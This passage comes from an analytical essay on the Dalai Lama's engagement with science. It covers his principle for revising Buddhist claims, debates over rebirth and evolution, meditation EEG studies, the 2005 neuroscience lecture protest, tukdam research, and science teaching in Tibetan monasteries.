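The principle can stop a failed search from counting against rebirth, but it doesn't provide any evidence for rebirth. Tsongkhapa didn't need it to provide evidence for carts, because he had independent evidence that they exist: anyone can see one.

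### The moon and rebirth

The rule works well for the moon. As a boy, the Dalai Lama saw through his telescope that the moon's mountains cast shadows. They would not have done so if the moon's surface produced its own light, so he gave up the scriptural claim that it did. He could not have defended the claim with the scope-of-negation principle, because he had found something incompatible with it rather than merely failing to find support for it.

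The Dalai Lama treats rebirth differently because he thinks present methods could not detect it. A scan can show that a brain has stopped working. But if a stream of consciousness is not made of matter, the scan would look the same whether or not the stream continued, so no brain scan has disproved rebirth.

In Dharamsala in May 1991, someone asked the Dalai Lama what would establish rebirth. He answered that there are two kinds of proof (Dalai Lama, 2013, *An Audience with His Holiness the Dalai Lama (1991)*). Anyone can check a scientist's result by repeating the procedure, but a person who remembers a past life has a proof that is difficult to share. He added that such an experience must not contradict what people know by ordinary means, since strong emotion can mislead, and that not everybody has to accept rebirth.

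But investigators can check some of this evidence. A child who claims to remember a past life may give names and places, and an investigator can find out whether they are right and whether the child could have learned them in an ordinary way. If a confirmed memory would count in favour of rebirth, many failed checks should count at least a little against it. Present methods can therefore provide some evidence about rebirth, even if brain scanners are the wrong tool.

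### Cosmology

The Dalai Lama rejects most of traditional Buddhist physics. The Abhidharma texts describe a flat world with a vast mountain, Meru, at its centre. In a German extract from the book, *Evolution und Karma* (2006), he writes that this cosmology never convinced him, and Jinpa reports that the Dalai Lama has discarded the whole system. According to the Stanford University News Service, he told scientists at the university in 1994 that the reductionist method, which explains things through their parts, was perfectly valid for the physical universe.

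The Dalai Lama keeps the Buddhist belief that there was no first beginning. He accepts that the Big Bang started this universe but holds that it had a cause, and Buddhist cosmology allows for an endless series of universes. Physicists have not settled whether anything came before the Big Bang, so his rule of giving up Buddhist claims that science disproves doesn't require him to abandon this one.

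### Evolution

He also rejects the traditional story of human origins, in which people degenerated from radiant, long-lived beings, and he calls Darwin's theory "a fairly coherent account of the evolution of human life on earth". But he objects to how it deals with mutation, altruism and sentience, and these objections drew the book's sharpest reviews.

He accepts that mutations happen naturally but finds it "unsatisfying" to call them purely random. He writes that the randomness may be a real feature of the world or may have some "hidden causality" behind it. The science journalist George Johnson (2005), in his review *The Universe in a Single Atom*, called this "Eastern religion's version of intelligent design". The biologist Deric Bownds (2006), in *The Dali Lama and evolutionary science. He’s an awesome guy, but……*, replied that scientists have a good idea of what random means here: cosmic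 radiation hits a piece of DNA, or an enzyme makes a copying error.

Both of Bownds's examples have causes. When biologists call mutations random, they mean that an organism's need for a mutation doesn't make it more likely to occur. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this in 1943 by growing many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposing them to a virus. If the virus had prompted bacteria to become resistant, each culture should have had a similar number of survivors. Instead, most had few or none, and a few had a great many because a resistant mutant had appeared in them before the virus was added and had multiplied.

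Darwin's theory is therefore compatible with a hidden cause of mutations that ignores what organisms need, but not with one that steers mutations towards sentient or compassionate beings, and nobody has evidence of such steering. The Dalai Lama's wording allows either reading, and Johnson's comparison with intelligent design is fair only if he meant the second. Tricycle noted that he also differs from intelligent design's advocates in never having asked schools to teach Buddhism as science.

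The Dalai Lama is wrong about altruism when he writes that evolutionary theory's "inability or unwillingness" to deal with it fully may be the theory's most important drawback. Bownds pointed to abundant models in which selfish genes produce altruistic behaviour, and to a computer simulation in which very simple agents evolved ways of cooperating. The best-known result dates from 1964, when the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings), b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. The formula doesn't explain compassion for strangers, which matters most to the Dalai Lama, but biologists have worked on that too.

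His argument about sentience is stronger. He argues that scientists draw the main division between inanimate matter and life, while Buddhists draw it between things that feel and things that don't. He adds that Darwin's theory leaves the origin of feeling unexamined. Bownds answered that sentience developed gradually as nervous systems became more complex, and that it helped animals survive. That may explain why feeling was useful, but it assumes that a complex nervous system produces feeling, which is the point in dispute.

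The Dalai Lama suggests that karma may have a central role in the origin of sentience, "through the media of energy and consciousness". Shermer criticized this as a "God of the Gaps" explanation, with karma in God's place. He wrote that cosmologists also use dark matter as a placeholder, but they know it is a label for something they have yet to discover, whereas believers treat God or karma as the answer.

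The Dalai Lama hasn't said how karma would do this. When a reporter from *Nature* asked him about the conflict at a press conference in Washington in November 2005, he conferred with his translator for some time and then said, "The question is where karma comes into the chain of causation," according to *Worlds Apart* (Johnson, 2006). His answer restates the problem, and he evidently still regarded it as open in a later dialogue, when he asked the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson whether organisms capable of consciousness arise just at random.

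### Consciousness and first-person methods

The Dalai Lama argues that scientists have not shown that everything reduces to matter. He calls the idea "as much a metaphysical position" as the belief that an intelligence created the world. Like Varela, he thinks that measurement leaves out what it is like to have an experience such as seeing blue, and he wants trained meditators to help study this.

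Owen Flanagan, a Duke University philosopher who took part in a dialogue on destructive emotions in Dharamsala, disagrees on both points. Flanagan (2014), in *Buddhism and the Scientific Image*, defends physicalism, the view that every mental state is a state of the body, as the best explanation of everything the sciences have found. He argues that researchers who assume physicalism are making good progress, and that natural selection would hardly have kept producing minds that had no physical effects.

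This argument is strongest against a mind that has no effects, which is not what Buddhists believe in. If a non-physical mind moves the body, it should cause something in the brain that physical causes can't account for, and no one has found such an effect. Flanagan's case for physicalism is strong but not conclusive, so the Dalai Lama can reject it without breaking his own rule.

Flanagan also doubts that meditation can reveal what the mind is made of. Some Buddhist philosophers report that careful attention shows the mind to be luminous and in no way physical. Their tradition already taught this, so their training may have produced the belief instead of confirming it. Skilled observers of their own experience also disagree about matters as basic as how the self seems, and they cannot directly check one another's observations. The objection is much weaker when meditators only describe how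 an experience feels, which Flanagan supports.

### Ethical limits

The book's ethical argument depends far less on Buddhist doctrine. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *The Universe in a Single Atom*, the Dalai Lama argues that science is not neutral, because people can use it for good or ill, and he wants compassion to guide it. He also warns believers that a spirituality that ignores science can harden into fundamentalism.

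His main example is genetics. He doesn't object to genetic research in general, but he worries about altering the genetic makeup of living things. In a passage Webster quotes in *The Dalai Lama’s View of Genetics*, he asks whether "we really know what the long-term impact will be". Someone who rejects rebirth and karma could share that worry. It is a reason to find out more before acting, but it doesn't establish how much evidence of safety would be enough.

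### Does the principle protect too much?

Flanagan's main objection to the scope-of-negation principle is that it would let people believe almost anything. For example, nobody should believe that leprechauns are holding up the letters on this page and moving too fast for anyone to catch them, even though nobody can strictly disprove it. People reasonably give up beliefs that the evidence makes improbable, and Flanagan thinks Buddhists would have to give up many more if they accepted evidence of that kind.

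A small calculation shows what the principle misses. Suppose a search would find a certain thing four times out of five if it existed, and would never report it by mistake. Someone who starts out thinking the thing is as likely to exist as not, and then searches without success, should lower the probability from one half to one sixth:

(½ × ⅕) ÷ (½ × ⅕ + ½ × 1) = ⅙

After a second independent failure, the probability falls to one in twenty-six. Neither search disproves the claim, so someone who waits for disproof would never have to change their mind.

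The principle still holds when a search had no chance of finding the thing, because the search's failure then shouldn't change the probability that the thing exists. The Dalai Lama is right about such cases, but he wrongly treats disproof as the only kind of evidence that could require him to give up a belief.

Jinpa's defence is that science has a limited domain. He told Tricycle that the Dalai Lama's rule applies to Buddhism's empirical claims, and that science cannot establish what is right or wrong. Asked what would happen if scientists found evidence against rebirth, he replied by asking what that evidence would look like.

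This works for ethics but not for rebirth, which is a claim about what happens after people die. Jinpa has also written that it is unclear whether the Dalai Lama thinks rebirth lies outside science by its nature or only for now. If it is only for now, he should want scientists to look for better methods, but if it is by nature, his promise to accept a disproof could never require him to give up belief in rebirth.

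Rob Hogendoorn, who has studied the dialogues, suggests that the principle may serve to protect morality. Tsongkhapa wanted to stop meditators who found no independent nature in things from concluding that nothing existed or mattered. Similarly, the Dalai Lama may be unwilling to give up rebirth without irrefutable proof against it, because so much of Tibetan morality depends on it in practice. This would explain his caution, but it gives no reason to think rebirth is true. It is also hard to reconcile with his argument in *Beyond Religion* that ethics can do without religious belief.

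Flanagan, who favours a Buddhism without rebirth, reports that the Dalai Lama once told him in private that he did not literally believe in reincarnation. Another scholar suspects a misunderstanding, since Buddhists can deny that a fixed self is reborn without denying rebirth. This explanation is more plausible, given that in 2011 the Dalai Lama published a detailed procedure for deciding the future of his own line of rebirths.

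Robert Thurman, a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism who has known the Dalai Lama since the 1960s, objects from the opposite side. The Dalai Lama tells scientists that karma, rebirth and nirvana are "Buddhist business", and Jinpa confirms that the dialogues set aside rebirth and karma, along with the scientists' physicalism. In *Secular Ethics*, Thurman (2015) recalls asking the Dalai Lama whether scientists want to know the nature of reality, and whether Buddhists think karma and rebirth are part of reality. He said yes to both. Thurman thinks the Dalai Lama avoids these subjects because he believes scientists are so committed to materialism that they couldn't discuss anything else with him if he raised them.

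That may well have been good diplomacy, but Thurman is right that it is inconsistent. A doctrine that the two sides agree not to discuss isn't being tested. Researchers have since recorded meditators after their deaths, but even a striking result would not show that anyone had been reborn.

### What he told Sagan and Gage

Admirers often cite the Dalai Lama's conversation with Sagan as evidence of his openness. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Sagan, Dalai Lama Bridged Deep Intellectual Divide* (2007) places the filmed meeting in Ithaca, New York, in early 1991, and Open Culture's *Carl Sagan & the Dalai Lama Meet in 1991* (2016) also gives 1991, though the meeting is sometimes dated to 1989.

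In the transcript in Faena's *Carl Sagan And The Dalai Lama Discuss Buddhism And Science*, the Dalai Lama says that Buddhists should rely on a finding that contradicts scripture. If science proved that the mind does not continue after death, then "theoretically speaking" Buddhists would have to accept it. When Sagan asked what that would do to reincarnation, the Dalai Lama defended the belief. He said that without some continuity of life or being, the Big Bang would have had either no cause, which he found "uncomfortable", or a creator, which would raise more questions. This argument is weak because discomfort is not evidence, and even if the Big Bang had an earlier cause, that cause need not have been a mind.

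Sagan asked the Dalai Lama whether any conceivable finding would make him stop being a Buddhist, but never asked what sort of finding would count as proof. In one published version of the transcript, the Dalai Lama replies, "I don't think so". In Faena's version, which omits those words, he says that Buddhists would accept a careful experimental finding at once.

Ann Druyan, Sagan's wife and co-writer, remembered a simpler answer: "Well, of course, yes, we would give it up." Her version leaves out "theoretically speaking" and the defence of rebirth. Sagan's recollection, which Open Culture quotes, is closer to the transcript. He said the Dalai Lama added "mischievously" that reincarnation would be hard to disprove. In Thurman's retelling, the Dalai Lama rubs his hands together and asks how they should set up the experiment, and Sagan has no answer.

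The neuroscientist Fred Gage had a similar exchange at a dialogue on how experience changes the brain. He asked the Dalai Lama what would happen if neuroscience contradicted Buddhist philosophy. Gage told *Nature* in 2004 that the Dalai Lama replied that the philosophy would have to change. Gage and Druyan both recalled this rule but not the principle that limits it. The Dalai Lama probably meant what he told them, since he had already given up the belief in Mount Meru, but he was never likely to have to give up his belief in rebirth.

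### Lopez on the history of the claim

The historian of Buddhism Donald Lopez is sceptical of the claim that Buddhism and science agree. In *Buddhism and Science* (2008) he traces it to the colonial period, when Buddhist leaders in Asia were answering the charge that their religion was superstition. In the early twentieth century, according to *Exploring Buddhism & Science*, the Chinese reformer Taixu called Buddhism "the only religion which does not contradict science". Over the years, Buddhists and their admirers have matched the Buddha's teaching with the mechanistic universe, evolution, relativity and the Big Bang, and the claim of agreement has stayed much the same while the meanings of "Buddhism" and "science" have changed.

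If Buddhism agreed with the mechanistic physics of the nineteenth century and then with the physics that replaced it, the agreement can't have been very specific. Some of the Dalai Lama's own parallels have this weakness. He writes that Einstein's theory gave an "empirically tested texture" to his understanding of time in the work of Nagarjuna, the second-century philosopher of emptiness. But a test of relativity doesn't test Nagarjuna's arguments, because they make no predictions like those Einstein's equations make about how much two clocks will differ.

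Lopez's criticism applies less to the parts of the book where the Dalai Lama admits a conflict and gives up the Buddhist claim. Lopez also worries about what Buddhists lose by making their religion fit science, since they could end up seeing the Buddha as no more than a good man. Jinpa is more hopeful and expects Buddhism to gain a sounder understanding of the physical world. The Dalai Lama avoids the outcome Lopez fears by holding on to karma and rebirth, but he has not given scientists a reason to accept either.

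## Experiments on meditators and science classes for monks and nuns

The Dalai Lama asks scientists to study meditation, though he doesn't design experiments or analyse data himself. His standing among Tibetans helps researchers recruit monks and hermits who might otherwise refuse. In *A Collaboration Between Science and Religion* (2003), an essay on destructive emotions such as anger and fear, he wrote that he had been encouraging scientists to examine advanced Tibetan practitioners to learn which effects of their practice might help people "outside the religious context". He added that the methods would be cheap because they require no factory, drug or injection.

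He added that experiments had already shown such practitioners to be happier, less prone to destructive emotions and more attuned to other people's feelings. He was claiming more than the evidence then supported. The best-known study of long-term meditators came out almost two years later, and it measured brain waves, not happiness or kindness.

### The gamma-wave study

*Long-term meditators self-induce high-amplitude gamma synchrony during mental practice* (Lutz, Greischar and colleagues, 2004) compared eight Buddhist practitioners with ten students using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The practitioners had trained for 15 to 40 years in the Nyingma and Kagyu schools of Tibetan Buddhism, not in the Dalai Lama's Gelug school. The team estimated that each had meditated for 10,000 to 50,000 hours, counting a day of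 retreat as eight hours. The students were new to meditation and practised for an hour a day in the week before the test.

Everyone tried to produce a state of unconditional loving-kindness and compassion, directed at no one in particular. They rested for 30 seconds and then meditated for 60, four times. The team looked for gamma waves, defined here as rhythms of 25 to 42 cycles per second, which neuroscientists associate with attention, working memory and conscious perception. When many neurons fire in sync, their small electric fields add up, and the rhythm at the scalp gets stronger.

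Gamma activity rose markedly relative to slower rhythms in all eight practitioners but in only two of the ten students. Muscles in the head also produce electrical activity at these frequencies, so someone who tenses up while concentrating can seem to have more gamma. On a second measure, which adjusted for muscle activity, the average rise was about 30 times greater in the practitioners than in the students. The practitioners also had a higher ratio of gamma to slow rhythms at rest, before meditating.

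These differences are large, but the study can't show that meditation caused them. If people with naturally strong gamma waves are more likely to take up meditation and continue for decades, the practitioners would have differed from the students before their first retreat. The groups also differed in age, culture and first language, and probably in diet and sleep, as Lutz and colleagues acknowledged. Age alone probably doesn't explain the resting difference, since it was still present when the team compared only the three youngest practitioners with the students. But three people is a very small sample, and the comparison didn't account for the other differences between the groups.

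A week's practice may also be too little for a novice to reach the state, in which case the study partly compares people who are meditating with people who are trying to.

Lutz and colleagues had one piece of evidence that pointed towards training. Practitioners with more hours of meditation tended to have a higher gamma ratio at rest, with a correlation of 0.79. With only eight people, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. The result was also the only one of six correlations to reach statistical significance, and it would not have done so after a standard correction for running six tests. Even a solid correlation could arise because people with strong gamma waves end up meditating more.

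In a better test, researchers would measure people's brains, randomly assign some of the people to learn meditation, and measure everyone again afterwards. Researchers can do this over months, but they can't assign volunteers to 30 years of practice.

*Increased Gamma Brainwave Amplitude Compared to Control in Three Different Meditation Traditions* later reported more gamma activity in meditators from three other traditions than in controls, but at 60 to 110 cycles per second. Lutz and colleagues had treated activity above 80 cycles per second as a sign of muscle tension, so the later study is not a clean replication of their work.

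The newest test is closer to the original and better controlled. *Simultaneous enhancement of stimulus-induced and stimulus-free gamma in open-eye meditators* (Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 long-term meditators in India with 30 non-meditators, matched to be of the same sex and nearly the same age. The meditators belonged to the Brahma Kumaris, a spiritual movement whose members meditate with their eyes open, and averaged about 10,700 hours of practice. They had stronger gamma than the controls both during meditation and when looking at striped patterns, which evoke a separate gamma rhythm in the brain's visual areas.

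Matching the controls to the meditators addresses the objection about age but not self-selection. Administrators at the movement's centres recommended the meditators, and the movement encourages celibacy and a particular diet, either of which might affect the results. The meditators reported less stress and more mindfulness than the controls, but neither score correlated with gamma power. Strong gamma may therefore distinguish experienced meditators without making them calmer.

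*The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a recent systematic review, still cites the 2004 result and states that long-term training "induced" the gamma waves, but the 2004 study's design doesn't justify that causal claim. The association between training and gamma waves now looks real, because studies have found it in several traditions and it remained after matching for age. It is still unclear whether meditation causes the extra gamma waves or what they do for the people who have them.

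### The protest against his 2005 lecture

In 2005 the Society for Neuroscience, which had more than 37,000 members, invited the Dalai Lama to give the first in a series of lectures by people from outside the field. The architect Frank Gehry was to give the second. Some neuroscientists wanted the society to cancel the Dalai Lama's lecture, whose announced subject was "The Neuroscience of Meditation".

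Carol Barnes, the president of the Society for Neuroscience, received their petition on 15 August with 568 signatures, according to the society's newsletter, *NQ Fall 2005* (2005). Of the signers, 544 supported the petition, 23 opposed it and one was neutral. By October it had more than 700 signatures, according to an AFP report included in the Pluralism Project's *Neuroscientists Protest Against Dalai Lama Speaking at Conference* (2005). A rival petition in favour of the lecture drew more than 200 signatures.

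Some critics objected to the Dalai Lama's role as a religious leader. Jianguo Gu, who helped organise the petition, thought a prominent religious leader had no place at a scientific event, as the Mail & Guardian's *Plan for Dalai Lama lecture angers neuroscientists* (2005) reported. In the Society for Neuroscience's *NQ Summer 2005* (2005), Lu-Yang Wang of the University of Toronto argued that the Dalai Lama's legitimacy rested on reincarnation, a doctrine that conflicts with the foundation of neuroscience. Howard Fields, a neuroscientist in San Francisco, replied that the Dalai Lama's writings did not postulate a soul or an afterlife. Fields was right about the soul, but the Dalai Lama's writings on rebirth contradict his claim about the afterlife.

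Yi Rao, a neuroscientist at Northwestern University, made the best scientific case against the lecture in a letter to the newsletter. He expected the Dalai Lama to claim that science had proved that Tibetan Buddhist practices promote compassion. Rao wrote that proving this would require showing that meditation both correlates with and causes a pattern of brain activity, and then that this activity both correlates with and causes compassion. He thought researchers were at "step zero". He also complained that no objective scientist without declared ties to the Dalai Lama had published rigorous research on the subject.

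Rao overlooked or discounted the gamma-wave study, which reported a correlation for the first link in his chain. He was right that nobody had established the rest, and the ties he complained of were real. Lutz and colleagues thanked the Dalai Lama for "encouragement and advice", and one of them, Matthieu Ricard, belonged to a Buddhist monastery in Kathmandu. Another team member, Richard Davidson, sat on the board of the Mind and Life Institute. These ties are a good reason to want replications by independent researchers, but they don't make the measurements wrong.

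Supporters of the lecture suspected that the protest was political. Many believed that China had prompted it, according to Phayul, a Tibetan exile news site. John Hannigan, a professor at Wayne State University, pointed out that the petition opened with the Dalai Lama's "controversial political agenda". Rao answered that only 14 of the 544 signatories lived in China and that 229 were not of Chinese origin. He added that he belonged to Amnesty International and that China had banned an article he co-wrote criticizing its policies.

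By Rao's own figures, 315 of the signatories, or 58 per cent, were of Chinese origin. Politics probably influenced some of them, given how the petition began, but that is not evidence that Beijing organised it. The signatories' motives also do not affect whether Rao's argument was sound.

The society's council decided unanimously to go ahead. Barnes said that the Dalai Lama had been in dialogue with leading neuroscientists for more than 15 years, that he had agreed not to talk about religion or politics, and that no speaker's views represented the society's. The newsletter printed letters from both sides.

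The Dalai Lama spoke in Washington on 12 November to about 14,000 people, most of them watching on screens in overflow rooms, according to Scientific American's *Talking Up Enlightenment*. In *Dalai Drama Averted?*, the reporter Ishani Ganguli counted one protester, who stood silently holding a conference bag with a barely legible message in pen. She noted that he said surprisingly little about research on meditation. He talked mostly about compassion and the ethical use of science, and promised to be "the first patient" if surgeons learned to cut hatred and jealousy out of the brain.

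In *Science at the Crossroads* (2005), an article based on the lecture, he was more careful than Rao had predicted. He wrote that the evidence that mental training changes the brain came from "preliminary reports". He asked scientists to specify which kind of meditation they were testing, because the Tibetan word for it covers practices as different as stilling the mind and reasoning about one's own impermanence. He also asked them to separate what meditators observe in their own minds from the metaphysics that Buddhists attach to it. He recommended a secular ethics, as he had in *Ethics for the New Millennium*.

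### Brain recordings after death

Tibetans believe that some advanced meditators remain in meditation for days or weeks after their breathing and heartbeat have stopped, a state they call *tukdam*. Witnesses describe bodies that stay supple, feel warm around the heart and don't smell. When decay sets in, Tibetans conclude that the meditation has ended.

The Dalai Lama described tukdam to Davidson in 1995, and a research project grew out of that conversation, according to *Life in Suspension with Death* (2024). His office became a partner in the project, wrote to 28 monasteries and nunneries asking for help finding candidates, and was often the first to hear of a death. The researchers needed this help because Tibetan practitioners tend to keep their attainments secret, and some Tibetans believe that touching the body too soon disturbs the meditation.

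Lott, Yeshi and colleagues published the first EEG results in *No Detectable Electroencephalographic Activity After Clinical Declaration of Death* (2021). They had heard of 27 possible cases, received permission to record 13 and obtained usable data from seven. The earliest recording took place 26 hours after death, and the other six took place between three and five days after.

The team played sounds to the bodies through earphones. One test used a repeated tone that occasionally changed pitch. Living brains react to the change within a fraction of a second even when the person isn't paying attention, and some do so even in a vegetative state. The other test used 4,000 clicks, and the brainstem normally responds to each within ten milliseconds. The averaged recordings of five living people, made with the same equipment in similarly difficult conditions, contained both responses. The researchers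 found neither response in any of the seven bodies.

These seven brains were therefore very unlikely to have still been processing sound when the team recorded them. The equipment picked up normal responses in living subjects, so this negative finding counts even under the Dalai Lama's scope-of-negation principle. However, it doesn't cover the first 26 hours after death, and Lott and colleagues add that brainstem activity might have been too weak to reach the scalp.

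The recordings also can't settle the religious claim. In the Dalai Lama's account, the coarser levels of mind have already dissolved in tukdam, leaving only a very subtle level that no one knows how to measure. A believer would expect no ordinary brain activity, but would probably have welcomed a signal too.

Lott and colleagues tested a more modest hypothesis, that leftover activity in the brainstem might slow decomposition, and found no support for it. The study also could not establish whether decomposition slows at all, because doctors screened out bodies that smelled or had begun to decay, and the team recorded no ordinary bodies for comparison. The seven bodies may simply have been at the slow end of the normal range.

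Later writers still treat the question as open. *Death and Happiness* (2025), by a researcher who had taken recording equipment to a dead monk's room in 2008, refers to findings of delayed decomposition from the wider project. *Tukdam, Different Ontological Bodies, and Making Tibetan Deaths Visible* (2025) describes tukdam as not yet adequately explained in biomedical terms. But an explanation is needed only if the delay is real, and to show that, researchers would have to measure ordinary bodies kept in the same conditions.

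### Science in the monasteries

The Dalai Lama has also pressed for monks and nuns to learn science. He can't order it, because the large monasteries govern themselves and their abbots have the final say. In the early twentieth century, conservative Gelug monks blocked reforms that the 13th Dalai Lama wanted.

In 1998 the Dalai Lama asked the Tibet-Institut Rikon, a Tibetan Buddhist centre in Switzerland, to bring science to monks and nuns in India. Its project, Science Meets Dharma, started classes at eight Gelug monasteries in southern India in 2001 or 2002; the institute's *Science meets Dharma* (2013) gives both dates. The optional classes were held in the students' free time at noon, with two lessons a day, five days a week. They covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and earth science, and emphasised simple experiments. Over ten years about 300 monks and nuns received a four-year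 science education. About 80 per cent of the foreign volunteers who taught them had no teaching experience, according to the evaluators Inverness Research (2018).

Science for Monks began around 2000 as a series of workshops for selected monastics, some of whom later trained to lead science education in their communities. The Dalai Lama's office created the program with the Library of Tibetan Works and Archives in Dharamsala and an American family foundation, according to the foundation's head in HuffPost's *Beyond the Robe*. Nuns did not have their own workshop until October 2017, when an all-female faculty taught one (Inverness Research, 2017).

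Emory University in Atlanta runs the largest programme, the Emory-Tibet Science Initiative. The Dalai Lama approved its plan in 2007. Between 2008 and 2013, visiting scientists taught 91 monks and nuns for a month each summer, according to Emory's *ETSI Overview*. By 2013 the Gelug monasteries had decided to make science a regular subject, and in summer 2014 a six-year course in the philosophy of science, physics, neuroscience and biology began at three of the biggest. Enrolment grew from 345 that year to 1,496 in 2019, when the first class, of more than 230, graduated. The examination for the Geshe degree, which the Dalai Lama holds, now includes questions on biology, neuroscience and physics.

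The course includes subjects he has doubts about. *Making evolution stick* describes a sticky-note activity that biologists used to teach monks at Gaden and Sera Jey how evolution works.

Teaching science to monks and nuns on a large scale first required textbooks and Tibetan words for scientific ideas. *Science book binds East and West* (Clark, 2007) reports that Emory gave the Dalai Lama its first handbook for monastics in October 2007. Emory's programme has since published 19 primers in Tibetan and English. It also promotes a new Tibetan vocabulary for science and brings monastics to Atlanta for two-year residencies (Emory University, 2019).

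Finding teachers has been harder. The Swiss project warned in 2013 that the shortage threatened the whole effort, because qualified Tibetans could earn much more outside the monasteries. In 2019 the Emory programme had 114 teaching positions to fill. It has since begun training monastics to teach, and 59 took part in the summer of 2023, according to Emory University's *Emory Tibet Science Initiative Wraps Up Summer Programs* (2023).

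The monk Thabkhe crossed the Himalayas to India in 1997 and attended a Science Meets Dharma workshop at Sera in 2004, according to Lion's Roar's *How Buddhism Met Science*. He is probably the Geshé Thabkhe who spoke about ethics at the 2025 dialogue on artificial intelligence.

### Resistance and the appeal to faith

Some senior monks resisted at first, fearing that science would dilute traditional studies. A 2009 newspaper report, reposted by Phayul, said these fears were gradually easing, and the decision to require science suggests that they did. But science has not gained equal standing. Inverness Research (2019) observed that it was "still not uttered in the same breath as Buddhist philosophy".

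The Dalai Lama supported the classes partly for religious reasons. Opening Science for Monks in 2000, he said that monastics who studied science would "generate a steadfast and deep-rooted faith in the teachings of the Buddha". He thought comparing Buddhist and scientific views would also make the teachings more convincing to young Tibetans. He had practical reasons too, and in his 2003 essay he blamed Tibet's material backwardness partly on a lack of scientific knowledge.

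Science classes meant to strengthen Buddhist faith can succeed in teaching students to weigh evidence but fail to strengthen their faith if those students then give up belief in rebirth. The Dalai Lama evidently expects the classes to do both. Jinpa is less sure, and has warned that if traditional Buddhists come to see science as the only way of knowing what is real, many parts of their tradition become problematic.

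Enrolment figures can't show which of them is right or how much the students learn, but a small evaluation at Emory in 2022 did measure learning. Seven monastics resident there took a ten-week research methods course that undergraduates had designed and taught, and answered five questions before and after each lesson. Scores rose by an average of 13.4 per cent, or about two-thirds of a question. The questions were the same both times and the second quiz came straight after the lesson, so the gains are evidence only of short-term learning. The students' ratings of their own confidence and sense of belonging in science did not change significantly, and one student cited a dislike of math.

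All seven went on to work in research laboratories, and other graduates have started to produce their own research. *Inducing Lucid Dreaming Based on a Contemplative Practice of Compassion* (2026) describes an EEG study that five Tibetans (three monks, a nun and a lay teacher) helped to design during three months at Northwestern University in 2022. They also ran the overnight recordings, took part in the analysis and co-authored the paper. They wanted to find out whether people can deliberately bring on a lucid dream (one in which the dreamer knows that it is a dream) about Chenrezig. Chenrezig is the Tibetan name for Avalokiteshvara, the bodhisattva whom Tibetans believe the Dalai Lamas embody.
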